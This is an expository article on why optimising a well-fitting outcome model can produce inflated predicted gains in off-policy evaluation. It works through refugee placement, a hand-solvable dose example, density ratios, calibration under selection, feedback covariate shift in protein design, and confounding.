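# Why optimising a model that fits past data well can produce false policy gains

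## Estimating what a new policy would achieve from past data

Off-policy evaluation estimates how well a new decision rule would work, using records collected under an older rule. Doctors, advertisers and public agencies can use it when trying the new rule on people first would be slow or risky. In its most popular form, an analyst fits a statistical model to the records, uses a computer to search for the decisions with the highest predicted outcomes, and reports the average of those predictions as the expected result. That average can be much too high even when the model fits the records closely, because the search tends to choose decisions that the records hardly cover.

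Refugee placement is a well-studied example. In the United States, resettlement agencies choose where newly arrived refugee families will live. Bansak, Ferwerda and colleagues (2018), in *Improving refugee integration through data-driven algorithmic assignment*, used one of the largest agencies' records of 33,782 working-age refugees who arrived between 2011 and 2016. Each record gave the refugee's background (such as country of origin, language skills and age), where the agency sent them, and whether they had a job 90 days after arrival. Placement officers had chosen locations mostly by which local office had room. The researchers thought that better matching could get more people into work, since the same person may do well in one place and badly in another. In Swiss data, for example, speaking French helped African refugees more in French-speaking cantons than in German-speaking ones.

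The same problem arises with offers in place of towns. *When Offline Evaluation Misleads* (Lee, Dash and colleagues, 2026) describes an online marketplace that has to choose which push notification to send to each user, and finds out only weeks later whether the message led to a purchase or a booking.

A record has three parts: a case *x* (whatever the decision-maker knew about the person beforehand), a decision *t*, and an outcome *y*. When officers send each refugee to one of a few dozen towns, the record contains the outcome for that town but not for any of the others. Nobody can observe the same person's response to both a treatment and its alternative, which *Statistics and Causal Inference* (Holland, 1986) calls the "Fundamental Problem of Causal Inference". Holland's statistical solution is to estimate average effects instead of individual ones, by comparing people who went to one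 town with people who went to another. This works only if the two groups are comparable. If officers had sent the most driven refugees to Denver for reasons not recorded in the file, Denver would look better than it is.

A policy is a rule that assigns a decision to each case, and the historical policy is the one that produced the data (in the refugee case, the habits of the placement officers). *Q\**(*x*, *t*) is the true expected outcome when a case like *x* receives decision *t*. The true value of a policy π, *J\**(π), is the average outcome if π made the decisions for the whole population. The true gain of a new policy is its true value minus the historical policy's. An outcome model *Q̂*(*x*, *t*) is a fitted estimate of *Q\**.

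### Fitting, optimising and reporting

The procedure begins with the fit. The usual yardstick is the mean squared error, which is the average squared distance between prediction and recorded outcome:

$$\text{MSE}=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\bigl(\hat Q(x_i,t_i)-y_i\bigr)^2$$

If the model predicts that a refugee has a 0.6 chance of finding a job, the squared error is 0.16 if the refugee finds one (*y* = 1) and 0.36 if not (*y* = 0). Even a perfect model has some error, because finding work depends partly on luck. When the true chance is 0.6, predicting 0.6 gives an average squared error of 0.24. Least-squares fitting selects the function with the lowest average squared error on the training records from some family of functions.

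That family may not contain the true function, in which case the model is misspecified. Suppose every function in the family adds a personal score for each refugee to a fixed bonus for each town. Then none of them can represent French being more useful in Geneva than in Zurich, however many records are collected. Bastani, Bastani and McLaughlin (2026) point out in *Winner's Curse Drives False Promises in Data-Driven Decisions* that even the best function in too simple a family will overestimate outcomes for some combinations of person and place and underestimate them for others. (The "winner's curse" is the tendency of whatever looked best to turn out worse than expected.) Bansak and colleagues used a more flexible family than this by fitting a separate model for each location.

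Next comes optimisation. With no limits on numbers, the optimised policy simply gives each case the decision with the highest prediction:

$$\hat\pi(x)=\arg\max_{t}\hat Q(x,t)$$

Because towns have limited capacity, the refugee study limited each location to the number of cases it had actually received. A solver then looked for the assignment with the best average prediction within those limits. Since officers place families together, the researchers first converted the individual predictions into each family's predicted chance that at least one member would find work.

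The last step is to report the predicted gain, which is the average prediction under the optimised policy minus the average outcome under the historical one. For refugees who arrived in the third quarter of 2016 without ties that fixed their destination, Bansak and colleagues reported 34% employment under the actual placements and predicted 48% under the optimised ones. They noted that they had not tried the algorithm on new arrivals. *AI-based matching improves refugee employment in a double-blind randomized trial* (Bansak, Hainmueller and colleagues, 2026) reported the first randomised trial of the method; every earlier published estimate had come from past records.

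In this procedure *Q̂* does two jobs. It determines which decisions win, and it then supplies the score for the winners.

Before optimising a fitted model, analysts normally test it on records they set aside before the fit, and go ahead if its mean squared error on them is small. This held-out testing is a good guard against a model that has merely memorised its training data. Schulz-Kümpel and Fischer (2024) describe the quantity it estimates as the expected loss on a new data point "following the same distribution as the training data". That condition matters here because a held-out refugee also went where the old policy sent them. The test can compare the model's prediction for that town with what happened there, but it cannot check the predictions for the other towns, including the one that the optimised policy would choose. A held-out set therefore cannot score a new policy as directly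 as it scores a prediction model.

### Model-based and weighted estimates

Using the outcome model's predictions alone to value a policy is model-based evaluation, which Dudík, Langford and Li (2011), in *Doubly Robust Policy Evaluation and Learning*, call the direct method:

$$\hat J_{\text{MB}}(\pi)=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\hat Q\bigl(x_i,\pi(x_i)\bigr)$$

A model fitted to past data can produce an estimate for any policy, however different from past practice, because it predicts an outcome for any combination of case and decision.

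Inverse probability weighting (IPW) does without the model. It keeps the past cases that happened to receive the decision that the new policy recommends, and weights each by how unlikely that was. Let *m<sub>i</sub>* be 1 if the past decision matches the new policy's and 0 if it does not, and let *p<sub>i</sub>* be the probability with which the historical policy gave case *i* the decision it received:

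$$\hat J_{\text{IPW}}(\pi)=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\frac{m_i\,y_i}{p_i}$$

If the old policy sent people of a certain type to a town one time in four, each person sent there counts as four people: themselves and three similar people who went elsewhere.

Augmented IPW (AIPW) starts from the model's predictions and corrects them, wherever a match exists, by the weighted error that the match reveals:

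$$\hat J_{\text{AIPW}}(\pi)=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left[\hat Q\bigl(x_i,\pi(x_i)\bigr)+\frac{m_i\,\bigl(y_i-\hat Q(x_i,t_i)\bigr)}{p_i}\right]$$

Take three refugees whom a coin toss sent to town A or town B, so that *p* is 0.5 for each of them.

| Refugee | Went to | Found work | New policy's choice | Prediction for that choice | IPW term | AIPW term |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | 1 | A | 0.6 | 1 / 0.5 = 2 | 0.6 + 0.4 / 0.5 = 1.4 |
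| 2 | A | 0 | B | 0.7 | 0 (no match) | 0.7 (no correction) |
| 3 | B | 0 | B | 0.5 | 0 / 0.5 = 0 | 0.5 − 0.5 / 0.5 = −0.5 |

Averaging each of the last three columns gives 0.60 for the model-based estimate, 0.67 for IPW and 0.53 for AIPW. One of the three refugees found work, so the model-based predicted gain is 0.60 − 0.33, or 27 percentage points. Three cases are far too few to make any of these figures reliable, but they show what information each estimate uses. Refugee 2 never went to town B, so IPW drops that record, while the model-based estimate uses the predicted 0.7 without checking it against an outcome.

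A common variant of IPW divides by the sum of the weights instead of the number of cases, which here gives 2 / 4 = 0.50. *Robustness of Refugee-Matching Gains to Off-Policy Evaluation Choices* (Bansak, Paulson and colleagues, 2026) uses this variant and lists the conditions IPW needs to be valid. Among people with the same recorded characteristics, past placement must be unrelated to how well each person would have done in each town. Every decision the new policy makes must have had some chance of occurring under the old one. Finally, one refugee's placement must not affect another's prospects.

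If those conditions hold, the analyst knows the historical probabilities, and nobody used the same outcomes to choose the policy, IPW and AIPW are both right on average. This is true of AIPW even with a terrible outcome model, because the correction term removes the model's error on average. AIPW can also give the right answer with wrong probabilities if the outcome model is accurate. Model-based evaluation always needs an accurate outcome model, but it is attractive because the weighted estimates can be very noisy when there are many options and few past cases match.

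### The error that the model-based estimate carries

Define the residual as the prediction minus the true expected outcome:

$$R(x,t)=\hat Q(x,t)-Q^*(x,t)$$

A positive residual means that the model overestimates how well that decision would work for that case. "Residual" often refers to the gap between a prediction and a recorded outcome, but *R* excludes the luck in individual outcomes, so it can't be calculated from a single record.

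Since *Q̂* is by definition *Q\** plus *R*, the model-based estimate splits into two sums:

$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i}\hat Q\bigl(x_i,\pi(x_i)\bigr)=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i}Q^*\bigl(x_i,\pi(x_i)\bigr)+\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i}R\bigl(x_i,\pi(x_i)\bigr)$$

The first sum on the right is what the policy would truly achieve, on average, for these *N* people. Now hold the model and the policy fixed and average over fresh cases *X* from the same population:

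$$\mathbb{E}\bigl[\hat J_{\text{MB}}(\pi)\bigr]=J^*(\pi)+\mathbb{E}_{X}\bigl[R\bigl(X,\pi(X)\bigr)\bigr]$$

The model-based estimate equals the true value plus the average residual over the decisions that the new policy chooses. This is exact and holds for any model and any policy, however the analyst arrived at them. Bastani and colleagues build their 2026 argument on this result, and Dudík and colleagues gave an equivalent one in 2011 and explained why the average residual can be large. The analyst fits the model without knowing which policy it will later be used to evaluate, so it may fit poorly in the regions that matter for that policy, even if it fits closely elsewhere. *Triply Robust Off-Policy Evaluation* (2019) likewise attributes the method's well-known bias to new policies choosing actions that the old policy seldom chose.

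Dudík and colleagues also measured the bias on nine public classification datasets. They treated each possible label as a decision and hid the result of every label except one drawn at random. They then used the full labels to calculate the policy's true error rate for comparison. A linear model could not capture the losses well, and the direct method built on it had a much larger bias than either weighted estimate. The policy was a classifier trained by another method, so it had not been chosen for how well it scored under the linear model. Misspecification alone was enough to produce a bias, though optimisation might give that bias a reason to point upwards.

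The three refugees show how such an error can go unnoticed. Suppose their true chances of work in the towns the new policy picks are 0.6, 0.3 and 0.5. The residuals are then 0, 0.4 and 0, and the true value is 0.47, so the estimate of 0.60 is 13 points too high. Suppose also that the model is exactly right about refugee 2 in town A. Then it has no error on the three placements that took place, and the whole 13-point error comes from refugee 2's placement under the new policy, which was never made.

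If a fair coin had assigned thousands of refugees, about half of the people like refugee 2 would have gone to town B, and a held-out test would show that the model overrates their chances there. But suppose the old policy had sent such people to B one time in a thousand. An error of 0.4 on those placements would raise the group's average residual by only 0.0004 under the old policy, compared with 0.4 under a new policy that sends all of them to B.

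The same bookkeeping applies to gains. If the analyst subtracts the historical policy's observed average outcome, which contains no model error, the whole average residual ends up in the predicted gain. If the analyst uses the model's predictions for the historical policy as well, the spurious gain (the part of the predicted gain that does not exist) is a difference between two averages:

$$\text{spurious gain}=\mathbb{E}\bigl[R\bigl(X,\hat\pi(X)\bigr)\bigr]-\mathbb{E}\bigl[R(X,T)\bigr]$$

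Here *T* is the decision that the historical policy made. The second average is usually close to zero, partly because a least-squares fit with a constant term makes the prediction errors on the training records sum to zero. The error in the estimated gain then depends almost entirely on the average over the new decisions, and the records may contain very little information about those. When is that average large and positive even though the average over past decisions is near zero?

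## A worked example of a close fit with a worthless optimum

Bastani and colleagues answer this with an example small enough to solve by hand. It has no cases *x*, only a decision *t* between 0 and 1 that applies to everyone. It may help to picture *t* as the dose of a drug, measured as a fraction of the largest dose doctors have tried. The benefit rises in a straight line up to a peak of *y*<sub>max</sub> at dose *t*<sub>0</sub>, then falls in a straight line to nothing at *t* = 1:

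$$Q^*(t)=\begin{cases}\dfrac{t\,y_{\max}}{t_0} & t\le t_0\\[2ex]\dfrac{(1-t)\,y_{\max}}{1-t_0} & t>t_0\end{cases}$$

The data are nearly ideal. Past doses cover the whole range evenly, as if assigned at random, the outcomes have no random noise, and the number of records is unlimited. The only fault is that the model is a straight line through the origin, *Q̂*(*t*) = β*t*. With *t*<sub>0</sub> = 0.99 and *y*<sub>max</sub> = 100, the benefit climbs to 100 and then drops to zero over the last hundredth of the range.

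### Fitting the line

Because past decisions are uniform, an average over the records is an integral from 0 to 1. Setting the derivative of the mean squared error with respect to β to zero gives the least-squares slope:

$$\hat\beta=\frac{\int_0^1 t\,Q^*(t)\,dt}{\int_0^1 t^2\,dt}=\frac{(1+t_0)\,y_{\max}/6}{1/3}=\frac{(1+t_0)\,y_{\max}}{2}$$

For a least-squares line of this kind, the mean squared error equals the average squared outcome minus the average squared prediction. The average squared outcome is *y*<sub>max</sub>²/3 wherever the peak lies, and the average squared prediction is β̂²/3. Writing *e* = 1 − *t*<sub>0</sub> for the width of the falling stretch,

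$$\text{MSE}=\frac{y_{\max}^2}{3}-\frac{(2-e)^2\,y_{\max}^2}{12}=\frac{e\,(4-e)\,y_{\max}^2}{12}$$

With the numbers above, the slope is 99.5 and the mean squared error is 33.25. Its square root, the typical error, is about 5.8 on an outcome that runs from 0 to 100. The line accounts for 96% of the variance in outcomes, which most analysts would call an excellent fit.

A rising line is highest at its right-hand end, so the model's optimum is *t* = 1, where it predicts 99.5. The true outcome there is 0. Past decisions averaged 50, so the predicted gain is 49.5 and the true gain is −50. The best decision would deliver almost exactly 99.5, but the model puts the peak one hundredth too far to the right.

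Up to the peak, the predictions are too low by at most 1.5. Past the peak, the error rises until the predictions are too high by 99.5 at the end of the range. The last hundredth of the range produces 98% of the mean squared error, but it holds only 1% of the records, so the mean squared error is still small, at 5.8. Held-out records would give the same figure.

### Changing one ingredient at a time

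The width of the falling stretch is the easiest thing to vary.

| Width *e* | Prediction at *t* = 1 | True outcome at *t* = 1 | Typical error | Variance explained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 75 | 0 | 38.2 | none |
| 0.1 | 95 | 0 | 18.0 | 61% |
| 0.01 | 99.5 | 0 | 5.8 | 96% |
| 0.001 | 99.95 | 0 | 1.8 | 99.6% |

At a width of 0.5, nobody would use the model, since guessing 50 every time does better. As the stretch narrows, the typical error shrinks roughly with the square root of the width, but the false prediction gets slightly worse, with its bias rising towards 100. The bias disappears only when the width is exactly zero, because then the line is exactly right and *t* = 1 really is the best dose.

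A richer model helps only if its extra flexibility lets it turn down in the last hundredth of the range. Adding a constant term gives the line 1 + 98*t*, which still picks *t* = 1 and predicts 99. Adding a squared term as well lets the curve bend a little, but it also picks *t* = 1, with a prediction of 96.5. A family of lines with one free kink contains the true function, so it fits perfectly and picks 0.99. A cruder model that cuts the range into a hundred equal slices and averages the outcomes in each would also avoid *t* = 1, because it would score the last slice at 50 and the one before it at 99.5.

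If we keep the original line but forbid decisions above 0.99, the optimised decision is 0.99, with a predicted outcome of 98.5 and a true outcome of 100. The typical error is still 5.8, but the chosen decision is now the best one available. The limit has to be in the right place, because a limit of 0.995 gives a prediction of 99 and a true outcome of 50. A rule against doses with sparse records would not have found the right limit, because the records are as dense between 0.99 and 1 as anywhere else. The bad region has few records only because it is small. It contains 1% of the historical policy's decisions but, without a limit, all of the optimised policy's, a density ratio of 100 for the region as a whole.

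### How much depends on the cliff

Few outcomes go from best to worthless within a hundredth of the range, and Bastani and colleagues concede that such a drop might be unlikely in practice, but revenue from a single auction can behave this way. In the auctions that *Offline Learning of Reserve Prices from Censored Bids* (2026) studies, the seller sets a reserve, the lowest price it will accept. If only one bid reaches the reserve, the winner pays the reserve, and if none does, the seller earns nothing. With a single keen bidder, revenue rises with the reserve until the reserve passes what that bidder would pay, then falls to zero. But a seller who sets one reserve for many auctions meets bidders with different limits, so average revenue changes much more smoothly with the reserve than revenue from any one sale.

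Chemistry has better examples of cliffs, which drug researchers call "activity cliffs". *GraphCliff* (2025) describes them as cases where minor differences in a molecule's structure cause large and abrupt changes in its activity. *Investigating Graph Neural Networks and Classical Feature-Extraction Techniques* (2024) gives an example in which one small change makes a compound bind almost a thousand times more strongly. It also reports that prediction models, including highly flexible deep learning models, do significantly worse on compounds with many such cliffs, so choosing a more flexible family of models evidently does not guarantee good predictions there.

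A smaller drop makes the chosen policy less bad but still inflates its predicted gain. If the benefit falls from 100 to 80 over the last hundredth, instead of to zero, the refitted line predicts 100.7 at *t* = 1, which is 20.7 too high, and its typical error is 1.2. Both errors shrink by the same factor, so the error at the chosen decision is still about 17 times the typical error. The policy is no longer worthless, but its true gain over past practice is about 30 points, against a predicted 50.

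The steepness of the drop is harder to remove from the example. When there is one decision and the records cover it evenly, a large error can stay rare only if it appears suddenly. Bastani and colleagues reply that they needed the sudden drop only because their example has a single decision variable and no covariates (recorded characteristics of the person). Real problems have many, which leaves far more room for errors of this kind.

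The first half of that reply is convincing. English-speaking refugees from Moldova in their fifties are an example. Bastani and colleagues list the share of American refugee arrivals with each trait, and if the traits are independent, about 0.15% of arrivals have all three. That is some 50 people among 33,000, or roughly one for each of 43 towns. Even without a cliff, a model could be badly wrong about how this group would do in a particular town, because the group differs from the people the model learned from. Bastani and colleagues' second example uses ridge regression and produces a false gain even though the true relationship is a straight line.

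The second half is more of a conjecture. More room for error does not guarantee more error, and an error in a rare combination can be negative as easily as positive. Bastani and colleagues say only that one "might expect" the problem to grow with the number of features. On real refugee data, Bansak and colleagues found no sign that model-based gains were overly optimistic. They suggest that regularisation, the fitting constraints that pull estimates towards simple values, may have made their models' highest predictions too low.

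Another objection is that the bad region contains enough data to reveal the model's error. One record in a hundred comes from it, which would be 330 in a file of 33,000. Anyone who plotted the prediction errors against the dose would see a nearly flat line that rises sharply at the end, and would add a kink to the model. This is a fair criticism of the example as a picture of practice, because the error would fool only an analyst who looked at the mean squared error and nothing else.

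The plot becomes less reliable with more realistic data. Suppose that luck moves individual outcomes by 50 points either way and that there are only 1,000 records. About ten of them fall in the last hundredth, where the model is 49 points too high on average, with a standard error of about 18. A careful analyst would probably still notice the error. If the bad stretch is only 0.001 wide, it holds about one record, which is too few to show the error. With many covariates, the analyst also has to know where to look. The Moldovan data have about one outcome per town, and each outcome is either a job or no job.

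### Calibrated on average, wrong at the top

Bastani and colleagues also describe the fitted line as well calibrated. A model is calibrated when its predictions match what happens, so that about 60% of the refugees with a predicted chance of 0.6 find work. They argue that a highly accurate model "can simply always express confidence in its prediction". Whether this is right depends on what calibration means.

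*Calibration* (Van Calster, McLernon and colleagues, 2019) sets out four levels of calibration for medical risk models. Mean calibration compares the average prediction with the average outcome. The line passes, at 49.75 against 50. Weak calibration also requires that predictions be neither too extreme nor not extreme enough, which can be checked by regressing outcomes on predictions. The slope should be 1, and the line passes again with 0.985. Moderate calibration requires agreement at each predicted value. The line fails this test because a prediction of 99.5 goes with an outcome of 0. Strong calibration requires agreement for every combination of inputs, which is the same test in this example because each prediction belongs to a single dose. Van Calster and colleagues warn that a good intercept and slope do not guarantee a good calibration curve.

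How bad the failure looks depends on how far up the scale one looks:

| Past decisions included | Average prediction | Average outcome |
|---|---|---|
| All | 49.75 | 50 |
| Highest 10% of predictions | 94.5 | 90.9 |
| Highest 1% | 99.0 | 50 |
| Highest 0.1% | 99.5 | 5 |
| The single highest | 99.5 | 0 |

Calibration plots often sort cases into ten groups, and a gap of 3.6 points in the top group would worry few people. Summary figures are no better, because the gap between prediction and outcome averages only 1.2 points over past decisions, even with infinitely narrow groups. *Decision Making Needs Uncertainty Quantification [Lecture Notes]* (2026) points out that the usual summary depends on an arbitrary choice of groups, and that no grouping can be both coarse enough to average away noise and fine enough to locate the fault.

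The claim therefore holds for average calibration, and the line's predictions are within 1.5 points of the truth for 99% of past decisions. But the claim fails for the prediction that the optimiser uses. *Recalibration Methods for Improved Clinical Utility of Risk Scores* defines a risk model as calibrated at a value *r* if the event happens to a share *r* of the people whose predicted risk is *r*. Someone who will act on the highest prediction needs calibration at that value, where the line is almost as wrong as it could be.

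Real models can also fit most of the data well and be wrong where their predictions are highest. *Broad external validation of a multivariable risk prediction model for gastrointestinal malignancy* tested a cancer risk model on new patients with iron deficiency anaemia. The model was well calibrated for predicted risks up to about 17%, which covered some 92% of the patients. Above that it overestimated risk. Patients with a predicted risk of 30% had an observed risk of around 20%. This was harmless for the doctors, because those patients belonged in the highest-risk group anyway. But anyone who selected the patients with the highest predictions and used their average predicted risk to estimate how many had cancer would overestimate the number.

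*StartLux-Decision* (2026) measured how selection affects the predictions of an AI model that judges whether answers are correct. Of the single answers that the model rated 80–90% likely to be right, 92% were. When the researchers kept only the highest-rated of 32 candidate answers, accuracy in the same band fell to 78%. Random noise may explain part of this drop. Fan, Si and Zhang (2022), in *Calibration Matters*, distinguish between the bias that comes from picking the highest of several noisy predictions and model bias, which remains after the noise averages out. The line has only model bias, since its data contain no noise.

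Calibration at every predicted value would be enough in the dose example, because each prediction belongs to one dose. Somani, Joshi and colleagues (2026) prove more generally in *Lost in the Funnel* that a score calibrated at every value stays calibrated after selection if the selection depends only on the score and chance. Choosing among several decisions for each person breaks that condition, because the choice also depends on the predictions for the person's other options.

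Suppose half of all refugees are of type 1 and half of type 2, and the model gives everyone a 0.6 chance of work in town A. The true chances are 0.7 for type 1 and 0.5 for type 2, so the prediction is calibrated if the historical policy sent both types there equally often. For town B the model correctly predicts 0.65 for type 1 and 0.4 for type 2. The optimised policy therefore sends type 1 to B and type 2 to A. Everyone it sends to A has a predicted chance of 0.6 but a true chance of 0.5, even though the model was calibrated on the historical data at every value it produced.

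Somani and colleagues found a large effect of this kind in a commercial advertising system, where a model scores how relevant each advertisement is to a search and later filters remove some of the candidates. The same model's average calibration error was under 2 percentage points before filtering and about 8 points among the advertisements that survived. Nearly all of the increase arose among advertisements with similar scores, because the filters tended to keep those the model had overrated.

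## How optimisation changes the distribution of decisions

In the dose example, the drug and the patients stayed the same and only the doses changed. Past doses covered the whole range evenly, whereas the optimised policy gives everyone *t* = 1.

Let π<sub>0</sub>(*t* | *x*) be the probability that the historical policy gives decision *t* to case *x*. The probability of a particular record is then the product of three factors, for the case, the decision and the outcome:

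$$p(x)\;\pi_0(t\mid x)\;p(y\mid x,t)$$

and under the optimised policy it becomes

$$p(x)\;\hat\pi(t\mid x)\;p(y\mid x,t)$$

where the new middle factor is 1 for the decision that the policy picks for *x* and 0 for every other. Bastani and colleagues set up the problem in this way. The induced shift is the change in the middle factor. The same kinds of people arrive in the same proportions, and each decision works as well for them as it did before, so *Q\** stays the same. But the outcome model's input is the pair (*x*, *t*), and the mix of pairs is now different. Statisticians call this a covariate shift, which *Conformal Prediction Under Covariate Shift* (2019) defines as a change in the distribution of inputs while the distribution of outcomes for a given input stays fixed.

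### The density ratio

The density ratio measures how many times more often a pair occurs under the new policy than in the historical data. Since *p*(*x*) appears in both, it cancels:

$$w(x,t)=\frac{p(x)\,\hat\pi(t\mid x)}{p(x)\,\pi_0(t\mid x)}=\frac{\hat\pi(t\mid x)}{\pi_0(t\mid x)}$$

As long as the historical policy had some chance of making each of the new policy's choices, the ratio converts an average over past decisions into an average over new ones:

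$$\mathbb{E}\bigl[R(X,\hat\pi(X))\bigr]=\mathbb{E}\bigl[w(X,T)\,R(X,T)\bigr]$$

If a pair has a ratio of 50, an error there counts 50 times as much after the change as before. The IPW weight for record *i*, *m<sub>i</sub>*/*p<sub>i</sub>*, is the same ratio, *w*, for that record. The ratio also appears in bounds on the error at the chosen decision.

Suppose the historical policy chose one of *k* decisions with probability *p* for every kind of case, and the new policy always chooses that decision. The decision's probability goes from *p* to 1, so its density ratio is 1/*p*. The ratio for the other *k* − 1 decisions is 0.

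| Past share of the chosen decision | Density ratio | Matching records in 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2 | 5,000 |
| 5% | 20 | 500 |
| 0.5% | 200 | 50 |

The last column is also the "effective sample size" that Fannjiang and Listgarten (2020) recommend tracking in *Autofocused oracles for model-based design*. It equals the squared sum of the weights divided by the sum of the squared weights. At a past share of 0.5%, 10,000 records provide about as much information about the new policy as 50 records collected under it.

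The ratio can be large even under random assignment. If officers had drawn lots among 43 towns, each town's past probability would be 1/43, and any policy that picks one town per person would have a ratio of 43 for every person-town pair it chooses. Drawing lots makes the ratio known and finite, which IPW needs, but it also spreads the records across all 43 towns, leaving few for each.

On a continuous scale the ratio has no upper limit. In the dose example it was 100 for a policy that used only the top hundredth of the range, and it would be 1,000 for one that used only the top thousandth. *Doubly Robust Off-Policy Value and Gradient Estimation for Deterministic Policies* (2020) points out that the ratio for a single value exists only if the past policy gave that value a positive probability, which policies on a continuous scale usually do not. Any single dose in the example had a past probability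 of zero, so an analyst who looked for exact matches would almost certainly have to discard every record. Kallus and Zhou (2018), in *Policy Evaluation and Optimization with Continuous Treatments*, therefore count nearby decisions as partial matches. This relies on the outcome changing smoothly with the decision. In the dose example, counting all records between 0.98 and 1 as matches for *t* = 1 would give an estimate of about 75, when the true outcome is 0.

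### Overlap, and where records run out

Inverse propensity weighting (IPW) weights each past outcome by a ratio: the new policy's probability of making the decision that was made, divided by the historical policy's. If the historical policy never gave a certain decision to a certain kind of case, the denominator is zero. *Off-policy Bandits with Deficient Support* (Sachdeva, Su and Joachims, 2020) calls the condition that rules this out full support; others call it overlap. It has to hold for each kind of case separately. Pairs of case and decision that fail the condition are "blind spots". The new policy's support divergence is the share of its decisions that fall in these blind spots, averaged over cases.

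IPW in effect scores every blind spot as zero. Sachdeva and colleagues prove that its bias is minus the average outcome that the new policy would obtain there. If the records cover only decisions that the new policy would never make, the whole estimate is zero, as *Logging Policy Design for Off-Policy Evaluation* (2026) notes. The model-based estimate uses predictions for the blind spots, but these can't be checked against the records. Analysts often drop such cases from the evaluation. *DOLCE* (2025) objects that this typically changes the population under study, which doesn't help someone who wants to know about the dropped cases.

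Overlap is also a weak condition. A decision with a past share of 0.5% satisfies it, with a density ratio of 200.

A pair may be rare because the decision is rare, as when a resettlement office has only just opened, or because the kind of case is rare, like the English-speaking Moldovans in their fifties. The induced shift cannot make such people more common, so if they are 0.15% of arrivals, even the worst possible error about them adds only 0.15 percentage points to the predicted employment rate. But with enough recorded traits, almost everybody belongs to some rare group, and the small errors can add up.

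Rarity is hardest to notice when the decision and the kind of case are both common and only their combination is rare. Suppose the past placements were these:

| | Town A | Town B | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| French speakers | 4,900 | 100 | 5,000 |
| Others | 100 | 4,900 | 5,000 |
| Total | 5,000 | 5,000 | 10,000 |

A new policy sends every French speaker to B and everyone else to A. Each town still receives 5,000 people, but all 10,000 are now in combinations of language and town that made up 2% of the records, so the density ratio is 50. Anyone who counted the records by town, and then separately by language, would have found 5,000 people in each group and seen no problem.

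The same kind of oversight was possible in the refugee study, although the swap could not be as extreme. Because of the capacity limits, the optimised assignment could change only who went where, so comparing town totals before and after would not reveal the changes.

### Feedback covariate shift in protein design

In ordinary covariate shift, the new inputs do not depend on the training data. A model fitted in one hospital may be applied to older patients in another, but those patients would be there whatever the fitted model looked like. An optimised policy, by contrast, is derived from the fitted model, so a different set of records could have produced a different model, and with it a different policy and density ratio.

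Protein designers have studied this closely. An engineer measures a property such as brightness for a few hundred proteins, fits a model that predicts it from the protein's sequence, and searches for a new sequence with a higher predicted value. The sequence is the decision *t*. Fannjiang and Listgarten (2023), in *Is novelty predictable?*, describe a chicken-and-egg problem. The engineer could fit the model to be accurate for the sequences the search will select, but cannot know which those are until the model exists.

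Fannjiang, Bates and colleagues (2022), in *Conformal Prediction for the Design Problem*, called this "feedback covariate shift". In their definition, the training examples are independent draws from one distribution, and the particular examples drawn determine a second distribution of inputs. A new input comes from this second distribution, but its outcome depends on the input in the same way as before.

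An analyst can remove the feedback without removing the shift. With unlimited noiseless data, as in the dose example, every sample gives the same line and the same choice of *t* = 1, but the density ratio is just as large. Splitting the data also removes the feedback, because a policy chosen using a model fitted on one part doesn't depend on the other part. The problem is then an ordinary covariate shift.

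The method that Fannjiang and colleagues propose puts a range of plausible values around the predicted brightness of a designed protein, but does not correct the prediction itself. For each value the brightness might take, the method adds the protein to the data with that value and refits the model with each example left out in turn. It then compares the error on the new protein with the errors on the others, and keeps the value in the range if the new error is not unusually large. The comparison weights each example by its density ratio, recalculated for the designs that each altered dataset would have led to.

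With a target of 90%, the range contains the true value at least 90% of the time, for any number of training examples and any model, even a badly misspecified one. This rate is an average over repeated draws of training data and designs, so it is not guaranteed for any particular protein.

The method requires the training distribution to give some probability to every region where a design could fall, and the analyst must know or estimate both that distribution and the distribution of designs. Protein designers often know both, because they generated the training sequences by a known random process and chose the search procedure themselves. But few placement officers could state the probability that they would send a given family to Denver. The order of the training examples must also not affect the fitted model. The calculation can require a separate fit for every example and every candidate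 value, although some simple models need only about one fit per example, and splitting the data avoids most of the refitting.

The researchers tested the method on 8,192 variants of a fluorescent protein. Others had already measured all of them, so the true brightness of every design was known. The model learned from between 96 and 384 variants, and an adjustable setting controlled how strongly the search favoured high predictions. The ranges met the 90% target without exceeding it by much, but they widened as this setting increased. With 96 examples and the highest setting, many ranges covered every brightness in the dataset. For brightness at a red wavelength, the average prediction kept rising with the setting. But beyond a moderate setting, fewer designs had a range that lay wholly above the brightness of an existing protein, so there was less evidence of any improvement.

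In a second test, the model was trained on more than seven million examples of variants of a virus shell used in gene therapy. At the greediest setting, over 17% of the designs still received an infinitely wide range. *Generalized Conformal Predictive Systems Under Distributional Shifts* (2026) reused these data and found that similar weights can keep both single ranges and whole predicted distributions well calibrated.

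The 2022 method covers one round of design. *Conformal Validity Guarantees Exist for Any Data Distribution* (Prinster, Stanton and colleagues, 2024) extends it to many rounds, where the results of each round feed into the next.

These guarantees are less useful for a policy's predicted gain. A refugee either finds a job or does not, so a range that includes both outcomes is always correct but uninformative. Coverage of 90% also doesn't limit how far the other 10% fall short. Fannjiang and Listgarten think such methods may be unsuitable for choosing individual proteins and more useful for deciding how to configure a search, including how far it should go. Other methods limit the shift directly by keeping the new policy close to past practice.

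### Confounding, drift and reactions to deployment

A policy can also fall short of its predicted gain for reasons that have little to do with rare pairs.

| Problem | What goes wrong | Would randomised past decisions prevent it? |
|---|---|---|
| Induced shift | The new policy relies on pairs that were rare in the records | No |
| Confounding | A decision went to cases that differed in unrecorded ways, so its recorded results do not reflect its effect | Yes |
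| Drift | Cases or outcomes change over time, whatever the policy | No |
| Reaction to deployment | People behave differently because the model is in use | No |

*The Power and Limits of Predictive Approaches to Observational-Data-Driven Optimization* (Bertsimas and Kallus, 2016) gives an example of confounding. A university shop buys a hoodie for $19 and has sold it at $20 on half of all days and at $28 on the other half. It has plenty of data. Two consultants, Alice and Bob, build models that match the recorded frequencies exactly. Alice assumes demand did not differ between the two sets of days. She expects a daily profit of $1.11 at $20 and $1.00 at $28, so she recommends $20. In Bob's model, the shop tended to charge $20 on days when more customers would have paid $28. He expects $1.07 at $20 and $1.36 at $28, so he recommends $28.

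The density ratio is only 2 for either price, so sparse data cannot explain the disagreement. Setting the price by coin toss would settle it, because the days at each price would then be comparable. More records of the same kind or a more flexible model would not settle it. A coin toss would not address the induced shift, as the dose example showed.

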